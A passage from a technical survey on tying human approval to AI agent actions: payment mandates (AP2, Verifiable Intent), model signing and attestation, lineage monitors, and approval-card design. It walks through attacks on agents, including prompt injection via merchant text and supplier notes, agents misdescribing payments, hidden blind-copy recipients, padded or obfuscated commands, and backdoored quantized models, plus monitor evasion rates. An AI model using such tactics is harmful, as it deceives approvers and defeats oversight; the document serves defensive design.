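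When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The AI shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain the digest of the merchant's signed description.
3. A program known as the trusted surface shows the contents to the user, asks for consent and has the mandates signed.
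4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the description it signed and starts the payment.
6. The merchant and the payment companies return receipts that contain the digests of the mandates.

The shared digest is the most useful part of this design. As long as the receivers compare the digests, nobody can apply a Payment Mandate for a $199 pair of shoes to another purchase. The digest also does not reveal the shoes to the payment companies, which do not need to see them. But someone who knows the merchant's catalogue could compute digests for likely purchases and look for a match. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore requires a type of signature that includes randomness, which makes the signed description unpredictable.

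The trusted surface acts as a trusted renderer and also collects the user's answer. The specification requires it to run on deterministic code, without a language model. This rules out a narrated prompt, but deterministic code can still contain errors or malware. One company may play several roles, so the supplier of the shopping agent can also supply the trusted surface.

For the user's signature, the specification accepts either the user's own credential or the key of a trusted "agent provider", the company behind the agent. A provider's signature is the company's statement that the user agreed. A court or a bank may accept that, but it is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the user can use.

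AP2 also lets the agent buy things while the user is away. The user approves "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price and a list of permitted merchants. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for the purchase, and the receivers check them against the limits. An equivalent in the control room would be permitting the AI system to move up to 15 megawatts between listed feeders this week. This is much looser than the binding the dispatcher has for N-14, because the person approves a range of actions without seeing the one the agent takes.

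### Verifiable Intent and Microsoft's action binding

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification at version 0.1 in spring 2026, covers much of the same material with up to three layers of signatures. The payment credential's issuer signs a record containing the public key of the user's device. The device signs either a final purchase or a set of limits. If it signs limits, it includes the agent's public key, and the agent signs the final purchase. Each layer thus contains the public key needed to check the next one. Mastercard designed the format to work with other companies' agents, wallets and payment networks.

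| | AP2 v0.2 | Verifiable Intent v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs a purchase that the user has seen | The user, or a trusted agent provider | The user's device |
| Who signs a purchase within limits set earlier | The agent | The agent |
| How long a purchase approved by the user stays valid | Optional expiry time | About 15 minutes |
| How long the limits stay valid | Optional expiry time, as short as the task allows | 24 hours to 30 days |
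| What links the goods to the payment | The same digest in both mandates | The same digest in both mandates |

Someone who steals an agent's key could keep buying within the user's limits for up to 30 days, unless somebody revokes it. Under the specification, the agent's own signatures expire after about five minutes, but this does not help if the thief can make new ones. Mastercard's specification does not cover key management.

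Verifiable Intent also distinguishes fields that software must enforce from fields that only provide context. Receivers check the amount, payee and merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are context. A user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop can therefore rely on the price limit and the shop, but an unsuitable racket might still pass the checks. Software should enforce every field in the dispatcher's packet that affects the switching.

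Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of controls for AI agents, also covers actions other than payments. A Microsoft code sample shows a rule that requires at least two approvals and sets a 30-minute time limit, alongside a request to delete the record of user 12345. The rule doesn't specify exactly what the approvers are agreeing to. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit's design document ADR 0030 (architecture decision record) addresses this by tying each fresh approval to a digest of the operation in canonical form. The digest in an approval to delete user 12345 would then not match a request to delete user 12346. The substation controller could distinguish N-14 from N-41 in the same way, provided that it checks the digest immediately before it acts and accepts each approval only once.

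### Why a valid signature does not show what the user wanted

The most important finding from 2026 research on AP2 is that an attacker can influence the AI agent before anyone signs, without breaking the cryptography, so that all parties put valid signatures on the wrong content. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of the earlier version, already noted that AP2 enforces correct signatures but does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

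Aviv and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five deployment types. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that together covered all eight.

In one scenario, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that such a purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will become clear at checkout. The shopping agent then creates an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the payee. Another AI component should detect that both terms differ from the request, but a badly considered update to its instructions has made it too tolerant. The trusted surface shows the user the $80 limit and the merchant's explanation, and the user approves. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

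Every signature in this scenario is valid, and the trusted surface omits nothing. The user saw and approved $80, but only because the merchant's text had influenced both the limit and the reason for it. A signed record would support the merchant in a dispute, even though the user originally asked for something else.

Other threats in the catalogue involve a mismatch between what the user sees and what the user signs. The summary on the screen may differ from the signed fields, or malicious software may show a harmless decoy while applying the user's consent to another mandate. According to AP2's specification, verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each role saw. But a mandate is evidence of what the user saw only if the trusted surface worked correctly, and the signature cannot prove that it did.

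Jiang and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of events that breaks a given rule. They modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in 86 cases. Forty of these revealed previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. In many of these cases, each participant follows the specification, yet the combined result is wrong. For example, AP2's software can check that a payment is linked to the limits the user approved without checking that it is linked to the final purchase. It makes the second check only if the programmer supplies the expected digest.

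The researchers stress that they counted inconsistencies in specifications and models, not proven weaknesses in working payment systems. They confirmed ten representative findings from the four protocols in other ways, from attacks on running code to checks of what an interface would accept. The AP2 example is easy to fix because the software can refuse to continue without the expected digest.

The camera scenario is harder to fix. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and reject any limit above the user's own. For that last check, the surface needs to get the user's $50 limit from a source the agent cannot rewrite. But the dispatcher never named a limit, because the AI system proposed opening N-14. The control room would have to compare the packet with limits its engineers set in advance, such as a maximum load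 for S-3, before showing it to the dispatcher.

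## Tracing a recommendation to its model and data

The producer's signature on the dispatcher's packet shows only that someone used the AI system's key. The software with access to that key may have run last year's model, a tampered model or no model, or it may have given the right model a false load for feeder S-3. The packet would still pass every check in the control room. Designers can rule out some of these cases by adding evidence about the model's files, the computer that ran them and the input data.

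### Signed model files

A language model is a set of files. The largest contain the weights, the numbers that training produces. Others contain settings, templates for arranging the prompt, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The developer signs a list of the files' digests, and whoever loads the model checks the files against it. The Open Source Security Foundation published a format for such signatures in 2025, and the chip maker NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026).

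A successful check shows that the developer released these files, but not that they are the release the operator wanted. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed version, or a different model from the same developer. In the control room, the older version could be one from before engineers lowered the safe load on S-3. The loading software should therefore also check the model's name and version, or compare the files' digest with the exact one the operator approved. It must also refuse to start if the signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace the files can delete the signature too.

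The check adds almost no time if the software computes the digest during the download. In Kliukovkin's test on 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, this added less than 0.1% to the download time. Reading all the data again afterwards added 53%, which turned a 37-minute download into a 57-minute one. Neither figure includes checking the signature. A program with access to the stored files could still change them after the check.

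The signature has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which people often edit after the developer has signed the weights. Signing and checking the whole release stops this attack, but users of public model libraries rarely do so.

Quantized copies are harder to trace. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and the developer's signature doesn't match the resulting copy. A third party often does the conversion and can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who has added a backdoor can produce an equally valid signature. To show that a copy comes from the signed original, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

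Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for that check. All lacked a full description of the software environment used for the conversion, partly because the file format has no field for it. The environment matters because processors and compilers can round numbers differently, so two conversions of the same model may produce different files even if nobody tampered with either.

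Liu and Tsai did work out the missing details for four of the repositories, mainly a compiler setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. An electricity company could avoid the problem by quantizing the signed original itself and approving the digest of its own copy. Because a developer can sign a bad model, the company would still have to test it.

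### Attestation of the machine that ran the model

The control room may be far from the computer that runs the model, so operators need evidence of what that computer actually loaded. Remote attestation can provide it using a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the cloud company's administrators. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a digest of the software inside and signs a statement containing it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier: the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the digest matches an approved configuration, and the statement contains the verifier's fresh nonce.

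The verifier may then conclude that approved software started in a genuine TEE. It may not conclude that this software produced the recommendation, because another program could have written the packet while the approved model sat idle. The attestation has to cover the answer as well. For a single answer, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, have a trusted program in the TEE collect these values:

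h(q), h(M), h(T), h(r), G

Here h is a hash function, q is the query, M the model, T the tokenizer and r the response. G is a separate attestation from the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computation. The main processor signs all of this together with the digest of the trusted program. If h(r) matches the recommendation in the packet, the control room can conclude that this model gave this answer to this query, but not that the answer is right. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar certificate that also records the quantization level and the version of the software that ran the model.

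The attestation covers only what runs inside the TEE, which may not include the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attested a program that wraps an AI agent and applies a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. They tampered with the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in 100, and verification failed every time. But the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, so a user could verify which guardrail ran but not which weights those servers used. A verified guardrail can also be inaccurate, and one of the two they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

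Most customers of large AI companies are in the same position. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered attested answers through its normal interface, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service. Bicakci mentions a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TEE with a public attestation policy. An electricity company that wants attested recommendations may have to run a model with downloadable weights on suitable hardware.

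Estimates of the slowdown from confidential computing vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared CPUs and GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single GPU, while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a newer generation of GPU. Throughput in the table is the amount of text a system produces per second.

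| Test | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Intel processors | Throughput down by less than 10%, delay up by less than 20% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | NVIDIA H100 GPU | Throughput down by 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 GPU | Throughput down by 15% and 17%; wait for the first word up by 22% and 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200 GPUs | Throughput down by 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard software |
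| Chantasantitam and colleagues | H100 GPU, model with 8 billion parameters | One attested answer in 43 seconds instead of 15; a session of 50 prompts in 256 seconds instead of 227 |
| Jin and colleagues | Amazon server with a TEE | Responses 25–38% slower; 0.1 seconds to create an attestation and 0.005 to check it |

Asad and Grunseid trace much of the difference to software that sends the GPU many small commands, each of which takes longer over an encrypted channel. Bundling the commands removes most of the slowdown. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software, and they did not measure attestation itself. In the test by Chantasantitam and colleagues, both times come from a machine that was already using a TEE, and hashing the model took nearly all of the extra 29 seconds. The whole session took little longer because the software did not hash the model again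 for each of the 50 prompts. Even the slower time would be tolerable for a packet that stays valid for five minutes.

Security is a bigger concern than speed. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it on a fully updated machine to extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. With that key they could sign false attestations, and they also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they require physical access. Verifiers can protect themselves by accepting only processors on a list, or only machines known to be in a secure data centre. However, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, cites a 2026 paper on extracting the seed of a root key from one generation of AMD processors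 with software alone. Attestation makes remote tampering much harder, but a control room shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who owns the machine.

### Signed and hashed inputs

In an attested answer, h(q) identifies the input the model received but not where that input came from. A sensor on S-3 can sign each reading together with the time and a sequence number. The control room can then conclude that this sensor reported a given load, though the feeder's actual load may have been different.

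Software between the sensor and the signing program could still alter a reading. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a way to prevent this, called proof of execution. The device attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. If the function reads the sensor hardware itself, other software cannot change the value first. The proof would still be valid if the sensor were connected to the wrong cable.

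*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) connects signed inputs to the answer:

σ = Sign(h(p, σ_in, σ_M, y))

Here p is the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), σ_in is the signed record of the inputs, σ_M is the attestation of the model, and y is the output. Changing the model or any input breaks the chain. Since σ_in contains only a digest, the verifier doesn't need to see private data such as individual customers' electricity use.

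Text needs an extra step because software usually cleans it before the model reads it. Bicakci designed a record for AI-assisted grant evaluation that is similar to a decision packet. It contains digests of the original application, the cleaned version, the full text given to the model and the model's output. Cleaning removes text such as instructions in white letters on a white page, and a report lists anything suspicious that the software found. An auditor can later check for what Bicakci calls "input silencing", in which someone drops a passage that would have changed the score. However, the cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the auditor has to trust the log that recorded the original. The cleaning rules also miss tricks that nobody anticipated. Both limits would apply to the maintenance notes that the dispatcher's AI system reads.

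A load forecast may use thousands of readings, and software may not read them in a fixed order. An ordinary digest of the whole sequence would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for training data by hashing each record d together with its position and multiplying the results:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod p

In this formula, p is a large prime. The software can multiply in any order and get the same H, but replacing a record, repeating one or swapping two changes H. The calculation took about 2.5 milliseconds per record in their tests, so 10,000 records would take about 25 seconds on one processor core.

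### Following data through several steps

A digest identifies a file but does not show what data was used to make it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. This final step seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal.

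Their Cumulative Consent Ledger addresses this with lineage tracking. A trusted recorder notes the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and never relies on the agent's own description of them. Whenever the agent writes a file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry L of everything the agent read:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The rule is deliberately cautious. If the agent opened the invoices and a blank template, report.csv inherits from both, even if the agent copied nothing from the invoices. A legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so ancestry alone cannot tell it from the forbidden one. The monitor therefore also considers how the agent derived the file, and compares the result with the user's original restriction. It returns one of three verdicts:

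- **unknown**, if the record of the relevant history is incomplete;
- **violation**, if the history is complete and the action would break the restriction;
- **allowed**, in all other cases.

An action with an incomplete history can thus never count as allowed.

The control room might prohibit live recommendations from depending on data from the training simulator. Suppose an engineer saves simulated loads in a spreadsheet for an exercise, and the AI system later uses that spreadsheet in a forecast. The packet cites only the forecast, and its digest is correct. A lineage record would connect the forecast to the simulator if the recorder covered every program involved.

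Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It reported a violation in 107 cases, or 89.2%, missed seven and returned "unknown" in six. At 120 harmless points it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Each check took about 24 milliseconds.

They then let the monitor block actions with a "violation" or "unknown" verdict. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 (43.3% to 5.0%). For a second agent, based on Qwen3-8B, it fell from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

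Lineage contributed a lot to this. The full monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 without the links between files. The full monitor caught 60 when the attacks were adapted to evade it, and 51 when part of the record was missing. The test cases were scripted variants of 24 attack templates, and both models were small by 2026 standards. A more capable agent might move data in ways the recorder does not capture. The ledger also shows the history to the person who approves the action, but a study with 80 people gave less certain results for that display.

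### Authentic evidence, misleading selection

Suppose S-3 was at 60% of its limit at 14:00 and at 93% by 14:25. At 14:31 the AI system recommends moving another 12 megawatts there and cites the reading from 14:00. That reading has the sensor's signature, a correct digest and a clean lineage. The dispatcher sees only authentic evidence but gets the wrong impression of the load on S-3. An attacker who controls the AI system could cause this, but it could also happen without an attacker if the model cites whatever supports the action it has chosen.

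The record that Bicakci proposes would reveal a passage missing from a document, but not a whole document that nobody submitted. Engineers can limit the AI system's choice of evidence by listing what each type of action requires. A transfer to S-3 might require a reading less than a minute old from every sensor on the feeder, the feeder's current limit and all open maintenance notices. Software would reject a packet that lacked any of these. The list covers only facts that the engineers anticipated, which may not include a crane working next to the line that afternoon. Requiring everything that might matter would make the important reading hard to find among dozens of others.

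The control room can also get the load on S-3 directly and show it next to the AI system's figure. The AI system then cannot leave that reading out, even if both figures come from the same sensor. Catching a faulty sensor still requires an independent sensor or a calculation from the loads on neighbouring feeders. Someone also has to decide beforehand which values to fetch, so facts that nobody anticipated can still be missing.

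The approval card should indicate any missing evidence, which Hossain and colleagues make a design rule. For example, the card for S-3 could show that the AI system supplied no reading after 14:00. Software can detect such a gap only if it has information about which readings to expect. Sequence numbers help, and so does a value of H for the complete set of readings, if that value comes from the sensors' own data store and not from the AI system.

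When part of the record was missing in the ledger's test, blocking every "unknown" verdict reduced the share of legitimate runs that finished to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent with complete records. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person and stating clearly what evidence is missing. This would suit a control room, where the dispatcher can phone the substation and ask for the current load on S-3.

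## Turning the packet into a faithful description

Signatures protect the bytes of the packet, but not the step that turns `"power_kw": 12000` into "12 MW" for the dispatcher. People who wanted to sign contracts and forms electronically had the same problem long before AI agents existed.

### What you see is what you sign

"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the principle that the content a signer sees must match the content the signature covers. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, showed how easily this principle fails with ordinary office files. Dartmouth College, where Kain and Smith worked, was considering digital signatures for expense forms and time-stamped homework, a plan that relied on a file looking the same every time someone opened it.

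Many files did not. One of their Excel cells contained this formula:

```text
IF(DAY(NOW())<16, 2000, 20000)
```

The cell shows 2,000 in the first half of the month and 20,000 in the second. A manager could sign the form on the 10th, and the finance office could open it on the 20th, find a valid signature and pay ten times what the manager had approved. A Word document used the date in the same way to switch a witness's statement between "I did not have" and "I did have". An email loaded an image of text from a web server, so whoever ran the server could change the text after someone signed the email.

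In each case the reader sees V(O, x), where O is the signed file and x is everything else that affects its appearance. The signature covers only O. Kain and colleagues call the things in x hidden parameters, and they include the date, the viewer's computer, the viewer's mouse movements and the contents of remote files.

Signing products of the time that treated a document as a plain file, such as PGP, accepted all the altered Word, Excel and PDF documents. A product built into Microsoft Office did no better with Word and Excel, partly because it checked the signature as the document opened, before the contents changed. Another product blocked the date trick but still allowed macros, small programs inside a document that could do the same thing. One of the two kinds of signature in Adobe Acrobat resisted the attacks well, but Dartmouth dropped its plan.

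Those products are long out of date, but the problem remained. *Breaking the Specification* (2021) describes attacks on certified PDF contracts, whose certifier permits a few kinds of later change, such as additional signatures. An attacker can use the permitted changes to turn $100 into $100,000 and insert a different bank account, and the victim cannot detect it.

Kain and colleagues considered four remedies:

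- use a document format with no changeable content;
- make the signing software recognise changeable content and refuse to sign or verify it;
- sign the hidden parameters too, including the program that displays the document;
- check the document in a "clean room" that outside influences, such as a network connection, cannot reach.

They were not enthusiastic about any of the options. They hesitated to certify even one document format as free of changeable content because the formats had so many features, and signing every hidden parameter might not be feasible.

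All four remedies also need a computer that displays the document correctly. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) considered signatures made on general-purpose computers untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that such a machine is intact. Their method worked directly only for plain ASCII text, meaning unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation. Anything more elaborate would need a specially defined layout language. In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer used XML, a richer format, with signed stylesheets that determine how the data look on screen.

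Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the slogan "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees the bits they sign, only one of many possible representations of them. The objection is fair, but it is less of a problem for a decision packet than for a contract. A packet has no macros, formulas or layout of its own, so the designer can choose one representation and fix it. Most of x then depends on the program that draws the approval card.

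Even so, some hidden parameters remain. If the program looks up riverside/N-14 in an equipment database and displays a friendlier name, whoever edits the database can change the card. The time zone and window width can also change what the dispatcher reads.

### What makes a description faithful

A trusted renderer is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- Trusted code computes the words from the packet and from records that the AI system cannot alter.
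- Different packets give different cards. In symbols, if P₁ ≠ P₂, then R(P₁) ≠ R(P₂), where R is the renderer.
- The card shows everything that matters to the decision, in a form the approver can read.

Kodathala and colleagues require the first two, except that one marked region may contain the AI agent's own explanation. To check the requirement that different inputs produce different cards, they use a property test, which automatically generates many inputs and looks for two that produce the same card.

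Showing a different card for each different packet is necessary for readable completeness, but not sufficient. If a card omits the duration, packets for 30 minutes and 30 hours look the same, and the test fails. But a designer could pass the test by printing only the digest on each card, and no dispatcher would notice that `5b1f…e09a` had become `c27d…118f`. Differences that affect the switching must therefore appear in words and numbers. The nonce differs in every packet but does not affect the switching, so it does not need to be readable.

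Existing designs fail these conditions in simple ways. Kodathala and colleagues tested a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect AI systems to tools, that lets a tool's server ask the user a question. The software passes on the server's text unchanged. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. The protocol's specification already directs developers to use a different mode for sensitive requests, so the result is partly a warning to those who use the wrong one. In AP2, the sample card shows the merchant's name, but the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two merchants can look the same on screen.

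The dispatcher's own case shows what a faithful card can add. Suppose an attacker controls the AI system and has it request the opening of N-41. A narrated prompt might look like this:

```text
APPROVAL NEEDED

Routine balancing: open breaker N-14 and move 12 MW to
feeder S-3 for half an hour. S-3 has plenty of room.

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

A trusted renderer that works from the same request would draw this card:

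```text
OPEN BREAKER "riverside/N-41"
MOVE 12 MW TO FEEDER "riverside/S-3" FOR 30 MINUTES

WARNING: first request from this system for this breaker

Breaker        "riverside/N-41"
Move load to   "riverside/S-3"
Power          12 MW        (in packet: 12000 kW)
Duration       30 minutes   (in packet: 1800 s)
Requested by   grid-advisor-2 (signature valid)
Evidence       1 reading: "riverside/S-3/load"
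Rules          switching-rules-7
Approve by     14:36 UTC

[+] Explanation written by the AI system (NOT VERIFIED)

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

Showing the original values next to the converted ones would expose a programming error, such as one that turns half an hour into 18 minutes. The warning comes from the control room's own history of requests, which the AI system cannot edit.

The renderer cannot determine that N-41 is the wrong breaker, so the card shows no warning about it. The dispatcher still has to know the network well enough to notice the error. A careless attacker might help by leaving "N-14" in the explanation, where it contradicts the title, but a careful one would omit the number.

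### Six rules for the approval card

Kodathala and colleagues built their approval card to withstand specific attacks, and found that most of the attacks that worked on existing designs exploited what the person sees. Their card follows six rules:

1. Show what type each value has, and put text in quotation marks. Without this, the logical value true and the word "true" look identical, although software may treat them differently.
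2. Make hidden characters visible. The card replaces unusual characters with codes, reduces a run of blanks to a marker with a count, and shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them. Otherwise an attacker can push the harmful part of a command off the screen. In one demonstration, 3,000 blank Braille characters stood between the visible text and an instruction to download and run a program.
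3. Keep names chosen by the agent away from the card's own labels. An agent could call an argument "Verified by client", which a hurried reader might take for a result of the system's own checks. The card puts such names in a separate section and adds the prefix "arg." to each.
4. List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title. A compromised agent can add a second recipient in a field that people overlook. In the paper's main example, the agent emails a report to the user's boss as requested, but also sends a blind copy to the attacker.
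5. Flag any command that starts an interpreter and gives it code to run. A command such as `bash -c` begins with the name of a familiar program, but the text after it can do almost anything.
6. Label the agent's explanation as untrusted and hide it until the user opens it. The rest of the card is useless if the person decides on the basis of the explanation.

The researchers used a mathematical model of their design to show why the last rule matters. When they removed the assumption that people decide from the trusted fields, the model produced an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The approver's device still signs the correct digest of the real payment, so nothing looks wrong in the record afterwards.

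Hiding unusual characters is an old technique that achieves some of what Josang and Alfayyadh got from plain ASCII. But if street or equipment names contain accents, the designer has to allow those letters explicitly, and each one added may resemble a character already allowed.

A narrow packet format makes several of these precautions easier. If the format defines every label, the AI system cannot invent one, and if the renderer checks each breaker against the equipment list, an identifier padded with 3,000 blanks fails the check. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway applies the same idea to AI agents in general. Each tool has a declared list of the arguments it accepts, and the gateway refuses a request with any other argument. If a tool has no such list, every request to use it needs approval and carries a warning.

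Developers mostly have to build all this themselves. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten software frameworks for AI agents and found that those that handle structured arguments leave developers to draw the card. Only one, OpenClaw, provides a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of values. The review relied on reading code and documentation, and a careful developer can do better than the default. But someone who only switches on the approval step in a typical framework gets a pause and a question, with no assurance that the question describes the action.

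### When the action is a computer command

Faithful descriptions are harder to produce for coding agents, which write and run software. In Weng's example, an agent says it is applying the recommended editor settings, but the command contains a scrambled string that, once decoded, downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. A card showing the exact command would omit nothing, but few people could tell from it what the command would do.

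Weng calls the four conditions for a trustworthy approval Consent Integrity. The gap between machine commands and human meaning makes one of them especially hard to meet, which is that the description must highlight the facts that matter for security. These facts are:

- connections to the network, and where they lead;
- running code that came from the network;
- reading passwords, keys or other credentials;
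- destroying data irreversibly;
- gaining higher privileges on the machine;
- writing files outside the agent's working area.

To find these facts, the prototype's analyser removes padding, decodes scrambled text layer by layer, and opens any script the command would run. It also tracks where files came from, so if the agent downloads a file and runs it ten minutes later, the analyser reports the second step as running code from the network.

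No analyser can do this for every command. For instance, it may be unable to tell what a compiled program will do, because the program is a long list of processor instructions with no readable source. Weng therefore defines a weaker form of Consent Integrity, relative to a given analyser. The system must show every security fact that the analyser can reliably extract. When it cannot classify an action, it must mark that action as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same. The aim is to prevent any "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs after the person approved it without seeing either the danger or a warning that the action was uninspectable.

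Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by other people. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain privileges. The tldr-pages project collects examples of normal use. The analyser lets an action through without a prompt if it classifies the action as harmless.

| | Documented abuses (GTFOBins) | Ordinary commands (tldr-pages) |
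|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Passed silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Flagged for a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The analyser stopped 90% of the abuses but could explain the danger in only about a third of those. It marked the rest "uninspectable", a label it used even more often for ordinary commands. The two collections cover different tools, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but someone who sees "uninspectable" on this system still learns almost nothing about whether the command is an attack.

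Of the 133 commands in the 10% that passed silently, only 21 were clear misses, such as ways to open a command line from inside a text editor. Of the rest, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote files that would do harm only if something used them later, and eight were basic steps such as creating a folder. The figure was 15% until Weng extended the analyser's rules, but the improvement was measured on the same catalogue, so a new collection of abuses might give a worse result.

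Both problems in the table come largely from one list of trusted tools. The analyser can pass a command silently only if its tool is on the list, so all the abuses it passed silently used trusted tools. It marks most commands with other tools as uninspectable, and most of the ordinary commands with that label got it because their tool was missing from the list. If an engineer adds a text editor to the list, ordinary editing no longer causes prompts, but neither does an attack that uses the editor to open a command line. Removing the editor stops the attack but brings back the prompts.

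Weng concludes that a checker that only examines commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it. Monitoring commands as they run might help, but the prototype does not attempt this. The trade-off may be milder in daily work than in the table, because the tldr collection gives examples for 6,503 tools and a typical developer probably uses a few dozen of them most of the time. A short list could therefore cover much more than 4.1% of real commands.

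A separate set of 22 hand-made attacks produced no silent passes, but Weng wrote both the attacks and the analyser, and warns against relying on that result. An earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses.

None of these tests involved a real approval screen, and they used a simple program in place of a commercial AI agent. The prototype is about 500 lines of code and assumes that a trusted path exists and that the agent cannot bypass the analyser. The percentages therefore measure only how well the analyser describes commands.

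The control room can avoid most of this problem by limiting the AI system to a small set of actions. If there are 15 permitted switching actions, engineers can write and test a description for each, and the software can reject a packet with any other action instead of asking the dispatcher to judge it. The problem returns if someone also gives the AI system a command line on an engineering workstation.

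### Readable wallet transactions

Cryptocurrency wallets fall between a control room and a coding agent. An Ethereum transaction has well-defined fields, but anyone can publish a new program, called a smart contract, with actions no wallet maker has seen before, so wallet makers cannot write every description in advance. When a wallet has no description for an action, the user sees raw data and signs largely on trust, which is called blind signing.

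Two Ethereum standards address this. EIP-712 defines messages with named and typed fields, so that a wallet can separate a recipient from an amount. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) explains why field types alone are not enough. The same whole number could be a date, a percentage or a sum of money. To display a sum of money, the wallet also needs to know the number of decimal places, because the data contain no decimal point. If a token has six decimal places, 1,000 tokens appear in the data as 1,000,000,000, and a wallet that assumed 18 places would display a billionth of a token.

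Their standard adds a file called a descriptor, which contains the missing information. The wallet uses it as follows:

1. It checks that the network and the contract's address match those in the descriptor.
2. It finds the entry for the function that the transaction calls.
3. It converts each value into readable form, for example by adding the decimal point and the token's symbol.
4. It shows the purpose, such as "Send", with the fields below it or in a single sentence.

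If the wallet cannot complete the sentence, it must instead show the plain purpose and list the fields separately, because a partly filled sentence might mislead the user more than no sentence.

The standard expects an application's developers to write its descriptor, since they know best what their contract does. They may also have the strongest reason to misdescribe it. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation and its partners try to handle this. Anyone may submit a descriptor to a public registry, independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, started the standard, and the foundation took over as the registry's neutral host when it launched the scheme on 12 May 2026.

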